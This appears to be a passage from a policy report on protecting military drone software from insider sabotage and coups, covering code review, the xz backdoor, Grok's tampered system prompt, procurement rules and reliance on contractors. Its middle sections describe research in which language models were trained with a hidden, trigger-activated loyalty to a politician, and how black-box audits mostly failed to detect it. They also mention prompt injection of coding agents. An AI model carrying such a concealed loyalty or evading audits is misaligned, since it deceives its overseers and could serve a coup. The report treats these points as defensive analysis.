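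Release engineers might install a new version on 20 drones for a week, then on 200, and only then on all 2,000. If the drones start to crash, the engineers can roll back to the previous version. Drones should accept only older versions that are on a short signed list, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known security hole.

| Stage | Who could subvert it | What record would remain |
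|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The author | Her name on every edit |
| Review | A careless or disloyal reviewer, or an administrator who switches the rule off | Who approved which version, and any gap in the rule |
| Tests | Whoever writes the tests or reports the results | The results, stored with the version tested |
| Build | Whoever controls the build server | The signed build record, and a second build to compare |
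| Signing | Enough key holders acting together | Each holder's signature |
| Staged release | Release engineers who skip a stage | The version that each drone reports |
| Rollback | Release engineers who refuse it, or who choose an unsafe version | The order, and the version that each drone reports |

As with logs, the people in the middle column must not be able to edit these records. SLSA is not meant to protect against harm intended by the organisation that owns the software, so it does little against a minister or company chief who can order the whole team to make a change.

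### How often reviewers catch a bad change

Code review finds fewer bugs than most people expect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved, and a Microsoft study in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the Microsoft researchers concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and mainly help spread knowledge and keep code tidy.

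Reviewers also get tired. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that they pay less attention to the later parts of a change and review large changes less effectively. Some reviewers may barely read a change. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which about 65% of proposed changes drew no comments and 18% got a "looks good to me", though some of those changes probably needed no comment.

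These studies count accidental bugs, whereas a saboteur would try to make her change look harmless. There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers catch deliberate faults. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux project a handful of patches with planted flaws. Reviewers caught most of them, or all of them according to the project's own inquiry. But the test was small and the reviewers were unusually expert, so it is weak evidence of how well review would work elsewhere.

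Suppose reviewers in the imaginary force miss a disguised change half the time. The chance that at least one of the 40 engineers who write code is disloyal is 33%. If each disloyal engineer tries once, the chance that a bad change gets through is 18% with one reviewer, and about 10% with two who miss things independently. The second reviewer roughly halves the risk, a much smaller gain than the 40-fold cut from requiring two administrators to approve a command. An administrator can easily judge whether a colonel should be on the list of commanders, but a reviewer may not understand 500 lines of code that someone else wrote.

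A force can make review more effective by keeping changes small and having the system pick the reviewer at random, so that an author cannot choose a friend. It could require two reviewers for the few files that control whom a drone obeys and what it does when it loses contact. If those files change rarely, the extra work is small. Approvals within a minute or two of a long change suggest that the reviewers have stopped reading.

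*The End of Code Review* argues that AI coding agents should replace human reviewers. These agents may well find more ordinary bugs than tired human reviewers do. But if one company supplies both the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it, a dishonest person at that company could tamper with both, so the review would not be independent.

### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it for years in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes directly, and in March 2023 built a release for the first time.

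On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. The project kept a full history of its source code and signed its releases. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, later confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor (Larhzu (2024), in *xz backdoor*). The signatures were genuine but showed only who had made the releases. Nobody else had to approve a change or a release, so one person could write the code, build the package and sign it.

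Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor, which no reviewer had caught. He noticed that logins on a test system took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a debugging tool was reporting errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described how he traced these symptoms to their source and said he was not a security researcher. He privately alerted the Linux distributor Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release, and Debian went back to an older version the same day.

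Linux distributors adopt new software in stages, so the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, which limited the damage. On 28 March, one distributor, Arch Linux, switched to building the program from the project's source code instead of using the maintainer's package. Building from source would have kept this backdoor from working, so a controlled build server would probably have stopped the attack even with a dishonest maintainer.

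An automated force would know its engineers' real names, but it might be worse at noticing a backdoor. Thousands of outsiders run and examine a program like xz, and one of them found its backdoor after investigating a half-second delay. Perhaps only 200 people would ever see secret drone software run, and they may treat an odd delay as an ordinary fault to fix later.

### The change to Grok's instructions

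Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users on the social network X. It follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company can change without retraining the model. According to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to that prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

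Users discovered the change because Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The next day xAI said that it had reversed the change and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company had a review rule, but at least one person could change the live system without following it.

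xAI promised to publish the prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to Cheddar. It did not say who had made the change or what had happened to that person. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic comments, members of Congress asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The only account of the prompt change comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue employee.

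Grok's users noticed within hours because the result was absurd and public. Nobody would notice a quiet change to a drone's instructions, such as whose orders it follows first in an emergency, until one happened. Prompts and settings should therefore go through the same review, signing and staged release as code, and the drone itself should reject any version that has not, because office procedure alone would fail, as it did at xAI.

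### Why reading the code is not enough for a trained model

The software that recognises targets or plans routes is usually a trained model. Its code is short and may be ordinary, but its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. SLSA requires version control systems to show text changes in a form that people can read, and recommends the same for other files. Nobody can do that for weights in a way that would help a reviewer, because retraining can change nearly every number and the difference between two versions would look like noise.

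A reviewer can still read what went into the model, and Forethought recommends examining the training data and code as well as the model itself. Doing this by hand is slow. One small training experiment used about 60,000 sample conversations, far fewer than real models are trained on. At a minute each, one person would need about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, to read them.

Testing the finished model has a different weakness, because someone may have trained it to behave well in tests, as with the secretly loyal robots in Forethought's scenarios. Unwanted behaviour trained into a model can survive later safety training.

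### Audits for hidden loyalties

In 2025 researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic, an AI company, gave a language model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model about its aims never worked under realistic conditions.

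Lamerton and Roger built a harder test that is closer to a coup. They trained language models of three sizes to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that could help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. In their tests, the hidden behaviour appeared about 70% of the time when it was meant to and almost never otherwise.

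They then tried to find it by conversing with the models, using five methods and 30 attempts with each. What the auditors already knew made most of the difference:

| What the auditors knew | Success rate of the best method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name | 17% |

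An automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones either, unless the auditors gave it both the name and the trigger.

The 17% success rate, or five successes in 30 attempts, is still useful because the same methods produced no successes on models without the loyalty, once the researchers had checked the results by hand. An auditor who guessed the right name would have good reason to investigate. But when the researchers mixed the loyal examples into a larger amount of ordinary training data, the best result fell to one success in 30, and every attempt failed on one of those three models.

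A force worried about a coup can guess which names to test, since there are a limited number of presidents, generals and company chiefs. Triggers are harder to guess. Testing ten names against 100 possible triggers, with 20 automated conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, and the real trigger might not be among the 100.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations for anything worrying. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the top three was. These numbers are small, and the method missed some planted conversations, but finding one is enough for an investigator to start asking who planted it. Lamerton and Roger warn that a cleverer attacker could write training data that looks harmless to such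 a monitor.

These tests did not include methods that look inside the model. Earlier work found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity can expose some hidden behaviours, though nobody knows whether this works on a model trained to defeat it. A government that buys a drone's model should insist on receiving the weights and the training data, because auditors who could only send questions to a supplier's server did badly in both studies.

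These studies used language models, which auditors can question. Auditors can't question a model that only recognises vehicles in pictures, so they would have to rely on simulated missions, its training data and its inner workings. Such a model also has less capacity for complex loyalties, though someone could train it to ignore vehicles with a certain marking.

### What a reviewer can certify today

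For ordinary code, a reviewer can certify that two named people approved this exact version, that a controlled server built the file from it, and that the drone runs that file. For a weapon's model, a reviewer can certify that the drone holds the weights the testers used and, if the supplier kept proper records, which data and training code produced them. The reviewer can also report how many errors the model made in tests and which audits found nothing.

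Nobody can certify that a model has no hidden loyalty. If a model completes 3,000 simulated missions without disobeying, and real missions are like the simulated ones, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it would disobey in fewer than one mission in 1,000. But a plotter would choose a trigger that the testers were unlikely to simulate, so the 3,000 successes are weak evidence of how the model would behave when that trigger occurred.

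Engineers can rely less on the model by using a small, separate piece of ordinary code to check that each order carries a valid signature from a listed commander, and to stop the drone when someone uses the off-switch. Reviewers can carefully read the few hundred lines this would take. The model would still identify targets, so a hidden loyalty in it could still do harm. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, which would keep one dishonest supplier's model out of most of the fleet.

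## Keeping the checks when software is updated every few weeks

Checking code and models takes days or weeks, and an army at war may need new software sooner. If the imaginary force released a version every three weeks, its reviewers, testers and key holders would have to finish their work on each one within three weeks. In the United States, an official outside the project must also approve a government system before anyone uses it, and that approval can take longer than the software stays useful.

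### The traditional American approval

An authorization to operate is the formal US government decision that a system is secure enough to run. The officials who make it, called authorizing officials, are senior people who accept the risk on the government's behalf. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, follows an invented manager who wants to give a swarm of AI drones to Air Force, Army and Navy units:

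1. The manager looks for an official with authority over this kind of system. No public directory lists them.
2. The manager grades the system by how sensitive its information is.
3. The manager picks security requirements from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred.
4. The contractor builds them in and uploads evidence.
5. An assessor spends a week or two comparing the system with its documents.
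6. The official approves the system for up to three years, or sends the documents back.
7. The team monitors the system and reports significant changes, which may need another review.

The Army and Navy may then each want an approval of their own.

Carroll found no official figures on how long approval takes. One cybersecurity firm looked at 20 of its own projects and found that some took as long as 36 months. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it takes up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). On a first approval, much of the time passes before anyone examines the software, while managers search for an official, wait for passwords and guess what the official wants, none of which improves security.

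The examination itself would do little to stop a dishonest engineer, because she can put a backdoor in the version after the one the assessor sees. Many assessors also know little about AI, and Carroll describes some of their work as "compliance theater", meaning completed checklists that miss the real risks.

The approving official is a useful check because he does not work for the project. The Pentagon separates the people who approve systems from the people who buy them so that security is not sacrificed to cost and schedule. A general or company head who wanted to rush altered software into service would need the signature of someone outside his control. He might still find a lenient official, because officials are scarce and projects already look for whoever asks for the least paperwork.

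### Why armies want faster updates

In Ukraine, a weapon can become ineffective within weeks. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the American Excalibur shell, which steers by satellite signals, hit its target about 70% of the time when it first reached Ukraine. Six weeks later the figure was about 6%, because Russian jammers had adapted. Drones face the same jammers. Soldiers, manufacturers and analysts estimate that a new drone or radio link remains useful for between two weeks and three months. These estimates are not counts of software releases, but even at three months, six versions would become outdated during an 18-month approval.

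Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known faults were waiting for authorization. In GovCIO's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push*, a Pentagon official argues that software probably becomes less secure the longer approval takes.

Both arguments are about enemies and accidents. But delay can help against a coup, because plotters cannot make a last-minute change to the drones' software if every change must wait two weeks.

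### Which human checks the faster routes change

The Pentagon has opened several faster routes since 2018. The Software Acquisition Pathway, a 2020 process for buying military software, cuts much of the advance review of what a program should do and calls for a first working version within a year. It does not specify who reads the code. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route in March 2025, and Vance (2026) reports in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* that a new instruction again directs projects to use it.

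Continuous authorization changes more, because an official approves the pipeline (the automated system that builds, tests and releases the software) and the team can then release new versions without asking again. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run pioneered this in 2018, and the Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024. Automated tests and the team's own reviewers now check each significant change, and people outside the team no longer have to. Anyone who can switch off a test therefore gains some of the power that the authorizing official used to have, so the imaginary force should include those people in its inventory of dangerous powers.

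The Department of War's new instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Vance reports that the instruction treats pipelines as critical infrastructure that needs its own authorization, which is a sensible answer to this problem. Continuous authorization still helps only teams that already have a first approval. According to the department's *Play*, a guide to using AI in software work, many teams are still building the monitoring that continuous authorization requires.

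The Software Fast Track, which the Pentagon announced in April 2025, targets the first approval. Under the plan described in Carpenter's *DoD CIO Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), a supplier provides evidence about its software, an outside assessor examines it, a Pentagon official approves the software, and automated monitoring takes over. The official still makes the decision, but the assessor does the detailed review. The Pentagon received more than 400 replies to its request for comments. GovCIO's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that the summary of those replies called for a "high degree of independence" in assessors, and that finding enough assessors with clearances is a bottleneck. The scheme had not ended long waits by September 2026, when Stanley gave his figure of 18 months.

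In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaces periodic human checks with continuous automated ones. Carroll thinks it suits software in large data centres better than drones in the field, and that it is too new to judge. Continuous checks need an accurate picture of the network. Ryan McArthur, a Pentagon IT official, said at an industry event that he could not make decisions on "three-month-old Excel sheets" and could not "automate chaos" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*). The NSA had the same trouble with its spreadsheet of administrators.

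In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth said he wants the armed forces to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed authorizations and testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

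Thirty days is very little time to audit a model for hidden loyalties, because auditors in the experiments mostly failed unless they knew whom to suspect. By September 2026 the Pentagon's AI portal offered models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. A chatbot for office work is much less dangerous than a model that steers drones, but the strategy calls for rapid updates at every level of the forces.

The waiver board matters more for coup risk than the deadline does. It cannot waive the legal duty to authorize systems, but it probably could waive a two-person rule that exists only in department policy, so a leader planning a self-coup would want such a board. Legislators who want to keep that rule should write it into law.

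Congress has also been pushing for speed. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 sets deadlines for authorizations, lets projects appeal against delays and makes officials explain delays in writing. Carroll welcomes this because officials used to face no consequences for being slow. The act also gives officials who have doubts a new reason to sign.

### What testers and auditors report

As approvals speed up, independent testing matters more, but the Pentagon has cut it. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated other work. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own testers, but those testers work for the service that wants the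 weapon.

Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system* reports that the agency running the Pentagon's main identity system, which decides who may log in and what they may use, paid for no operational testing of it in fiscal year 2025. The agency admits that the system does not automatically check for conflicting rights across applications, so one engineer could gain the rights both to write software and to release it without setting off a warning.

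GAO reviewed five weapons projects in 2021 and found that three had signed contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. In September 2026 the Pentagon ordered its buyers to stop requiring outside assessments of contractors' cybersecurity in contracts, while keeping the basic security duties (MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). Officials cited a cost of almost $600,000 per certificate for small firms. The cost is a fair objection, but the change leaves the government relying more on contractors' word.

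### Finding enough reviewers

Automated tests can keep up with a fast update schedule, but human reviewers cannot speed up in the same way. The National Academies recommend that defence projects build and test the entire system at least daily.

Suppose each of the 40 engineers who write code makes five changes a week, and a colleague needs 1.5 hours to review each one. The reviews take 300 hours a week, or 7.5 full-time reviewers. If AI tools double the engineers' output, the force needs 15 reviewers.

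*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling output. Changes per active developer rose from 21 a month, about the same as the imaginary force's five a week, to 44. The firm did not find the extra reviewers it needed, and the load on each reviewer also doubled.

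The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers went from checking about 19% of changes to 84%. If the imaginary force followed the same path, its weekly figures would be:

| Each week | Before AI tools | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 200 | 400 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 7.5 | 15 |
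| Changes that no person reviews | 22 | 128 |
| Changes on which a person writes a comment | 78 | 84 |

The last row hardly changes. Reviewers at the firm seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and the extra changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grew in proportion, the force would need 26 reviewers instead of 15.

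He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, as measured by the share of changes developers had to undo. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs but not about sabotage, which developers would probably not notice in time to undo.

Suppose, as before, that a reviewer misses a disguised change half the time, and that only reviewers who write comments have read the change properly. The chance that at least one disloyal engineer gets a bad change through is then about 28% at the firm's old review rates and 30% at its new ones, compared with 18% if somebody read every change properly. Some reviewers who don't comment surely do read the code, so the first two figures are too high. But on these assumptions, most of the risk above 18% was there before the AI tools arrived, because reviewers were already approving many changes without comment.

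### Code whose author nobody can vet

By April 2026, about 90% of changes at the firm were labelled as AI-authored. Much of the vetting described earlier has no equivalent for an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of tasks by itself. An agent has no debts, relatives or criminal record to check, and no neighbours to interview.

An agent also gives plotters some advantages over a human accomplice. They do not have to win it over in secret, since anyone who can give it instructions can try to make it plant a fault, and an outsider may be able to do so by hiding instructions in a document it reads. If all 40 engineers use the same agent, someone who tampers with it at the supplier can affect all their work at once, whereas corrupting 40 engineers with separate loyalties would be much harder.

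In other ways agents are easier to control than people. A force can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy, test it thousands of times on tempting instructions, and take away its rights without a hearing. But DCSA's threat analysts reported that 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. The article's author works for a company that sells network security, and a general survey may not describe weapons makers. A force can check its own position by asking its security office to list every agent with access to the code and the rights each one has.

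MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's September instruction requires teams to treat AI-written code as unverified, review it as rigorously as human-written code, and keep a record of the models they used. A person must approve any AI change to functions that affect security or safety, and developers remain responsible for what the AI writes.

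GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it*, a supplier's account of its own product, describes AI agents whose changes carry the name of the developer who started them. The name does not show what the developer intended. A saboteur whose backdoor was discovered could say the AI had made a mistake, and investigators would need her instructions to the AI to disprove this. The force should therefore keep those instructions along with the code.

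The two-person rule also needs adjusting. If an engineer tells an AI agent to write a change and then approves it herself, two accounts have taken part but only one person. The force should count an agent and whoever started it as one person, and require somebody else to approve the change. No agent should be able to approve a change to who commands the drones.

### Spending the time where it matters

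He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. For the imaginary force, a better rule would be to review every change but give most of the time to the dangerous ones:

| Kind of change | Examples | Review | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Who may command the drones, the off-switch, signature checks, behaviour when contact is lost | Two people, three hours each | A month on 20 drones |
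| Ordinary | Camera controls, battery use | One person for half an hour, after automated tests | The normal staged release |
| Emergency | Radio frequencies, navigation settings | Two people on duty approve it, and others review it fully within three days | None, but only half the fleet at a time |

Suppose that 5% of the 400 weekly changes are dangerous and, for simplicity, that all the others are ordinary. The 20 dangerous ones take 120 hours to review and the other 380 take 190 hours. That requires 7.75 full-time reviewers, almost the same number as before the AI tools doubled the work.

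Reviewing low-risk changes more lightly saves time safely only if the force sorts the changes correctly. The xz backdoor was in a file-compression program, which most people would have called harmless. The force would have to build its drones so that an ordinary component cannot reach the software that handles commands. A program should sort changes by which files they touch, because an author who labeled her own change could choose the lighter review. Anyone who can edit the sorting rules could also send a dangerous change to the lighter review.

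The dangerous parts of the software should rarely need urgent changes, so a month's wait should usually be acceptable. Some changes to them will still be urgent, such as a fix for a flaw that lets an enemy forge commands. The force could shorten the wait for those if an official outside the project agreed, but it should keep both reviewers.

Plotters would probably try to use the emergency route, since they could call a coup an emergency. The drones themselves should therefore reject any emergency update that changes the list of commanders. A false emergency could still cut the radio links of half the fleet, but the other half would keep working.

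Reviews done after an emergency update are the ones most likely to be skipped. If the force sends out one emergency update a week and reviewers miss one in four, the drones will carry 13 unreviewed updates after a year. To prevent this, each emergency update could expire after three days unless reviewers approve it, and the drones would then return to the previous version automatically. If managers start asking for extensions every week, the force needs more reviewers or fewer emergency updates.

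## Relying on contractors and foreign technicians

Most of the checks described so far assume that a government can vet its engineers and give them orders. But few armed forces maintain all their own equipment. In the imaginary force, the manufacturer employs four of the 25 people who could do something dangerous alone, and a real force might depend on many more outsiders. An outside technician may misuse the access he needs for his work. His employer or home government may also call him back, leaving the force with machines that nobody can repair. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. For example, a government that bans foreign technicians to prevent misuse may ground its own fleet.

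### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a citizen, a national or a permanent resident. Microsoft, which runs much of the department's cloud computing, employs engineers all over the world, including in China. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that the company had got round the rule for nearly a decade.

Engineers in China could fix problems in the Pentagon's cloud by working through Americans known as digital escorts, who had security clearances and access to the system. The engineer met the escort on a Teams call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the Pentagon's network. The data there was unclassified, but some of it directly supported military operations.

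The escorts were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage, but many could not understand the commands. Insight Global, a staffing company, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but only preferring technical skills. Its roughly 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. But he thought the possible damage was limited, and said the escort provided "a recording and a witness".

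NIST's guidance on repairs at government sites already said escorts should be technically qualified. Pentagon officials had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to do the work. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for the company, said this would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

Microsoft replied that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that a review process called Lockbox checked requests for safety. Lockbox could in principle stop a bad command before it ran, but the company would not explain how it worked. There is no public evidence that any engineer in China used the arrangement to spy or do damage.

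An inventory of dangerous powers would probably miss outside engineers who work through escorts, because these engineers have no accounts. The logs would show the escort's name beside commands that he neither wrote nor understood. Suppose 20 such engineers worked on the imaginary force, and each had a 1% chance of being willing to plant a harmful command. The chance that at least one would try is 18%. Escorts who can't understand the commands wouldn't reduce the risk, but escorts who caught half of the harmful ones would cut the chance that one gets through to 9.5%.

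### What the security plan left out

Microsoft says it told the government about escorting in the security plans that cloud suppliers must submit. ProPublica obtained the plan dated 28 February 2025. About two thirds of the way through its 125 pages, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort staff who had not passed screening. The plan did not mention China, that the unscreened staff included foreigners living abroad, or that the escorts could work for a staffing company. An official could read and approve it without learning who was giving the escorts their commands.

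John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said officials had failed to ask "the perfect question". When ProPublica first asked the Pentagon's IT agency about escorts, a spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew of them.

No public record shows that outside assessors caught the omission either. Suppliers hire and pay the firms that assess them. Microsoft used Kratos, and a former Microsoft employee said Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos strongly denied this and pointed to its accreditation by an independent body, while Microsoft said it had followed the government's required process. Even an honest assessor may miss a gap if the job is only to check that a plan describes its controls accurately. A government could pay the assessors itself and ask each supplier to list everyone whose commands can reach the system, with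 their employer and the country they work from.

An escort had earlier complained to Microsoft and Insight Global over several years. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline. The IT agency's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case and passed the information to the agency's managers. Schiller also believed that Microsoft was conspiring with the Chinese government. ProPublica found no proof of this, and the claim may have made his valid concerns easier to ignore.

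### What has changed since

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud work three days after the first story about the practice, but maintained that it had monitored escorted sessions closely. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an outside audit and an investigation into whether those engineers had put anything in the code. The Pentagon also sent Microsoft a "letter of concern", which ProPublica describes as milder than the notice that can lead to a contract's termination. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*, Hegseth expected all other contractors to stop the practice too.

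Hegseth had written that no foreign engineer should ever have access to the department's systems, but the department soon said that it might accept escorted engineers from some countries. Its September 2025 rules allow staff only from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must identify the escort, the foreign engineer and the engineer's country, and record every command (ProPublica). Microsoft said it was committed to carrying out the rules.

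In December Congress put the country ban into law, covering both direct and indirect access. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that the ban applies even when an American supervises the work. GovWin also describes the ban as applying to citizens of the listed countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it applies to people physically located there. The difference matters because police in Shanghai can pressure any engineer who lives there, whatever his citizenship.

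Microsoft declined to comment on the law. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon had to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and then yearly for three years. In ProPublica's July 2026 podcast *How Microsoft's "Little Workaround" Created a Major Pentagon Threat*, host Jessica Lussenhop said the Pentagon had told reporter Renee Dudley that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

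Like other citizenship rules, the country ban would do little against a coup. The rule that escorts must understand the work is more useful, because such escorts can also catch a dishonest American. It will be expensive, since people with that skill can earn far more than $18 an hour.

### When the contractors left Afghanistan

For years the United States paid contractors to keep the Afghan air force flying. Afghan mechanics knew the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter from the Soviet occupation, but in 2016 the Pentagon decided to replace it with the American Black Hawk, partly because parts from Russia had become hard to get. Cunningham and Windrem, who both worked for SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, report in *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?* that the Pentagon had expected the Afghans to maintain their Mi-17s without help by 2019, and that the switch moved that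 date to 2030.

In 2020 Afghan mechanics could do about 40% of their air force's maintenance themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*. The share was much lower for the newest aircraft. Defense One's *Declassified Report Details Afghan Air Force Reliance on Contractors* says that contractors did all the Black Hawk maintenance as of September 2019, although the air force had assigned 152 Afghans to it.

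In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw from Afghanistan. In January 2021 SIGAR urged American commanders to finish a plan to keep up essential maintenance if the contractors had to leave. Task & Purpose's *The predictable collapse of the Afghan Air Force* reported that American advisers estimated Afghan aircraft would remain effective for no more than a few months without contractors.

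The contractors who maintained the Afghan Air Force's aircraft left in May and June 2021. According to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021), the share of Black Hawks ready to fly dropped from 77% in April and May to 39% in June, and the share of AC-208 attack planes from about 93% to 63%. Crews then flew the remaining aircraft harder and serviced them less often, so those broke down sooner. By the end of June, American officials had sent 25 helicopters to other countries for repair and were setting up a parts depot abroad, but these measures could not make up for the loss of mechanics at the airfields.

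Isolated Afghan bases ran out of ammunition, and wounded soldiers died because no aircraft could collect them. By the time the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, pilots had flown nearly a quarter of the military's aircraft out of the country. Cunningham and Windrem think that an air force able to sustain itself could have changed the outcome. They also blame corruption, mismanagement and poor morale, and the United States had stopped its own air strikes, so nobody can separate the effect of the missing mechanics from these other causes.

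### Saudi Arabia, the F-35 and Starlink

Saudi Arabia depends on British and American contractors to maintain its combat aircraft, and its suppliers have stayed. In 2019 an employee of the British arms company BAE Systems told Channel 4 that all Saudi jets would be grounded within one or two weeks if the company's staff left. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, argued in 2016 that the United States and Britain could end the Saudi air war in Yemen almost at once by withdrawing support.

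Neither government tested the claim. The United States stopped refuelling Saudi aircraft in 2018 and ended its support for offensive operations in 2021, but contractors went on servicing the jets. A British court ruling held up new export licences for about a year, while work under existing ones continued. Saudi Arabia wants to spend half its military budget at home by 2030 and says it had reached about a quarter by 2024. Even so, it has been seeking American F-35 fighters, and in November 2025 President Trump said he would sell them.

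In March 2025 several European politicians worried publicly that the United States could remotely disable European-owned F-35s, and the Pentagon answered that there was no "kill switch". The aircraft can take off without American permission, but it needs software updates, spare parts from a shared pool that the United States controls, and data files on enemy radars, prepared mostly by American laboratories. Without these it could still fly, but it would become less and less likely to survive a modern air defence.

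Cutting off an ally would also harm the United States, because companies in several partner countries make parts for every F-35. It still expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, kept the jets that Turkey had ordered, and found other makers for the Turkish parts. Israel negotiated the right to install some of its own systems and do more of its own maintenance. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch defence minister, suggested that owners could "jailbreak" the aircraft as people do with iPhones, but he did not explain how. If an aircraft accepts only software that its maker has signed, the owner would need the maker's keys or a serious flaw in the signature check to install anything else.

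Ukraine's army uses Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, to communicate and to steer drones. In 2022 Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered staff to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In March 2025 Musk wrote that the Ukrainian front would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but that he would never do so. Ukraine then had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 from Eutelsat, the main European alternative.

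In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited Starlink service in Ukraine to registered terminals, and Russian units using smuggled ones lost their connections. This helped Ukraine, but it also shows that a supplier can disconnect one side of a conflict and not the other, as it might want to do in a coup. AI companies that set conditions on military use of their models have a similar power if the models run on the companies' servers.

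### What a foreign supplier can do about a coup

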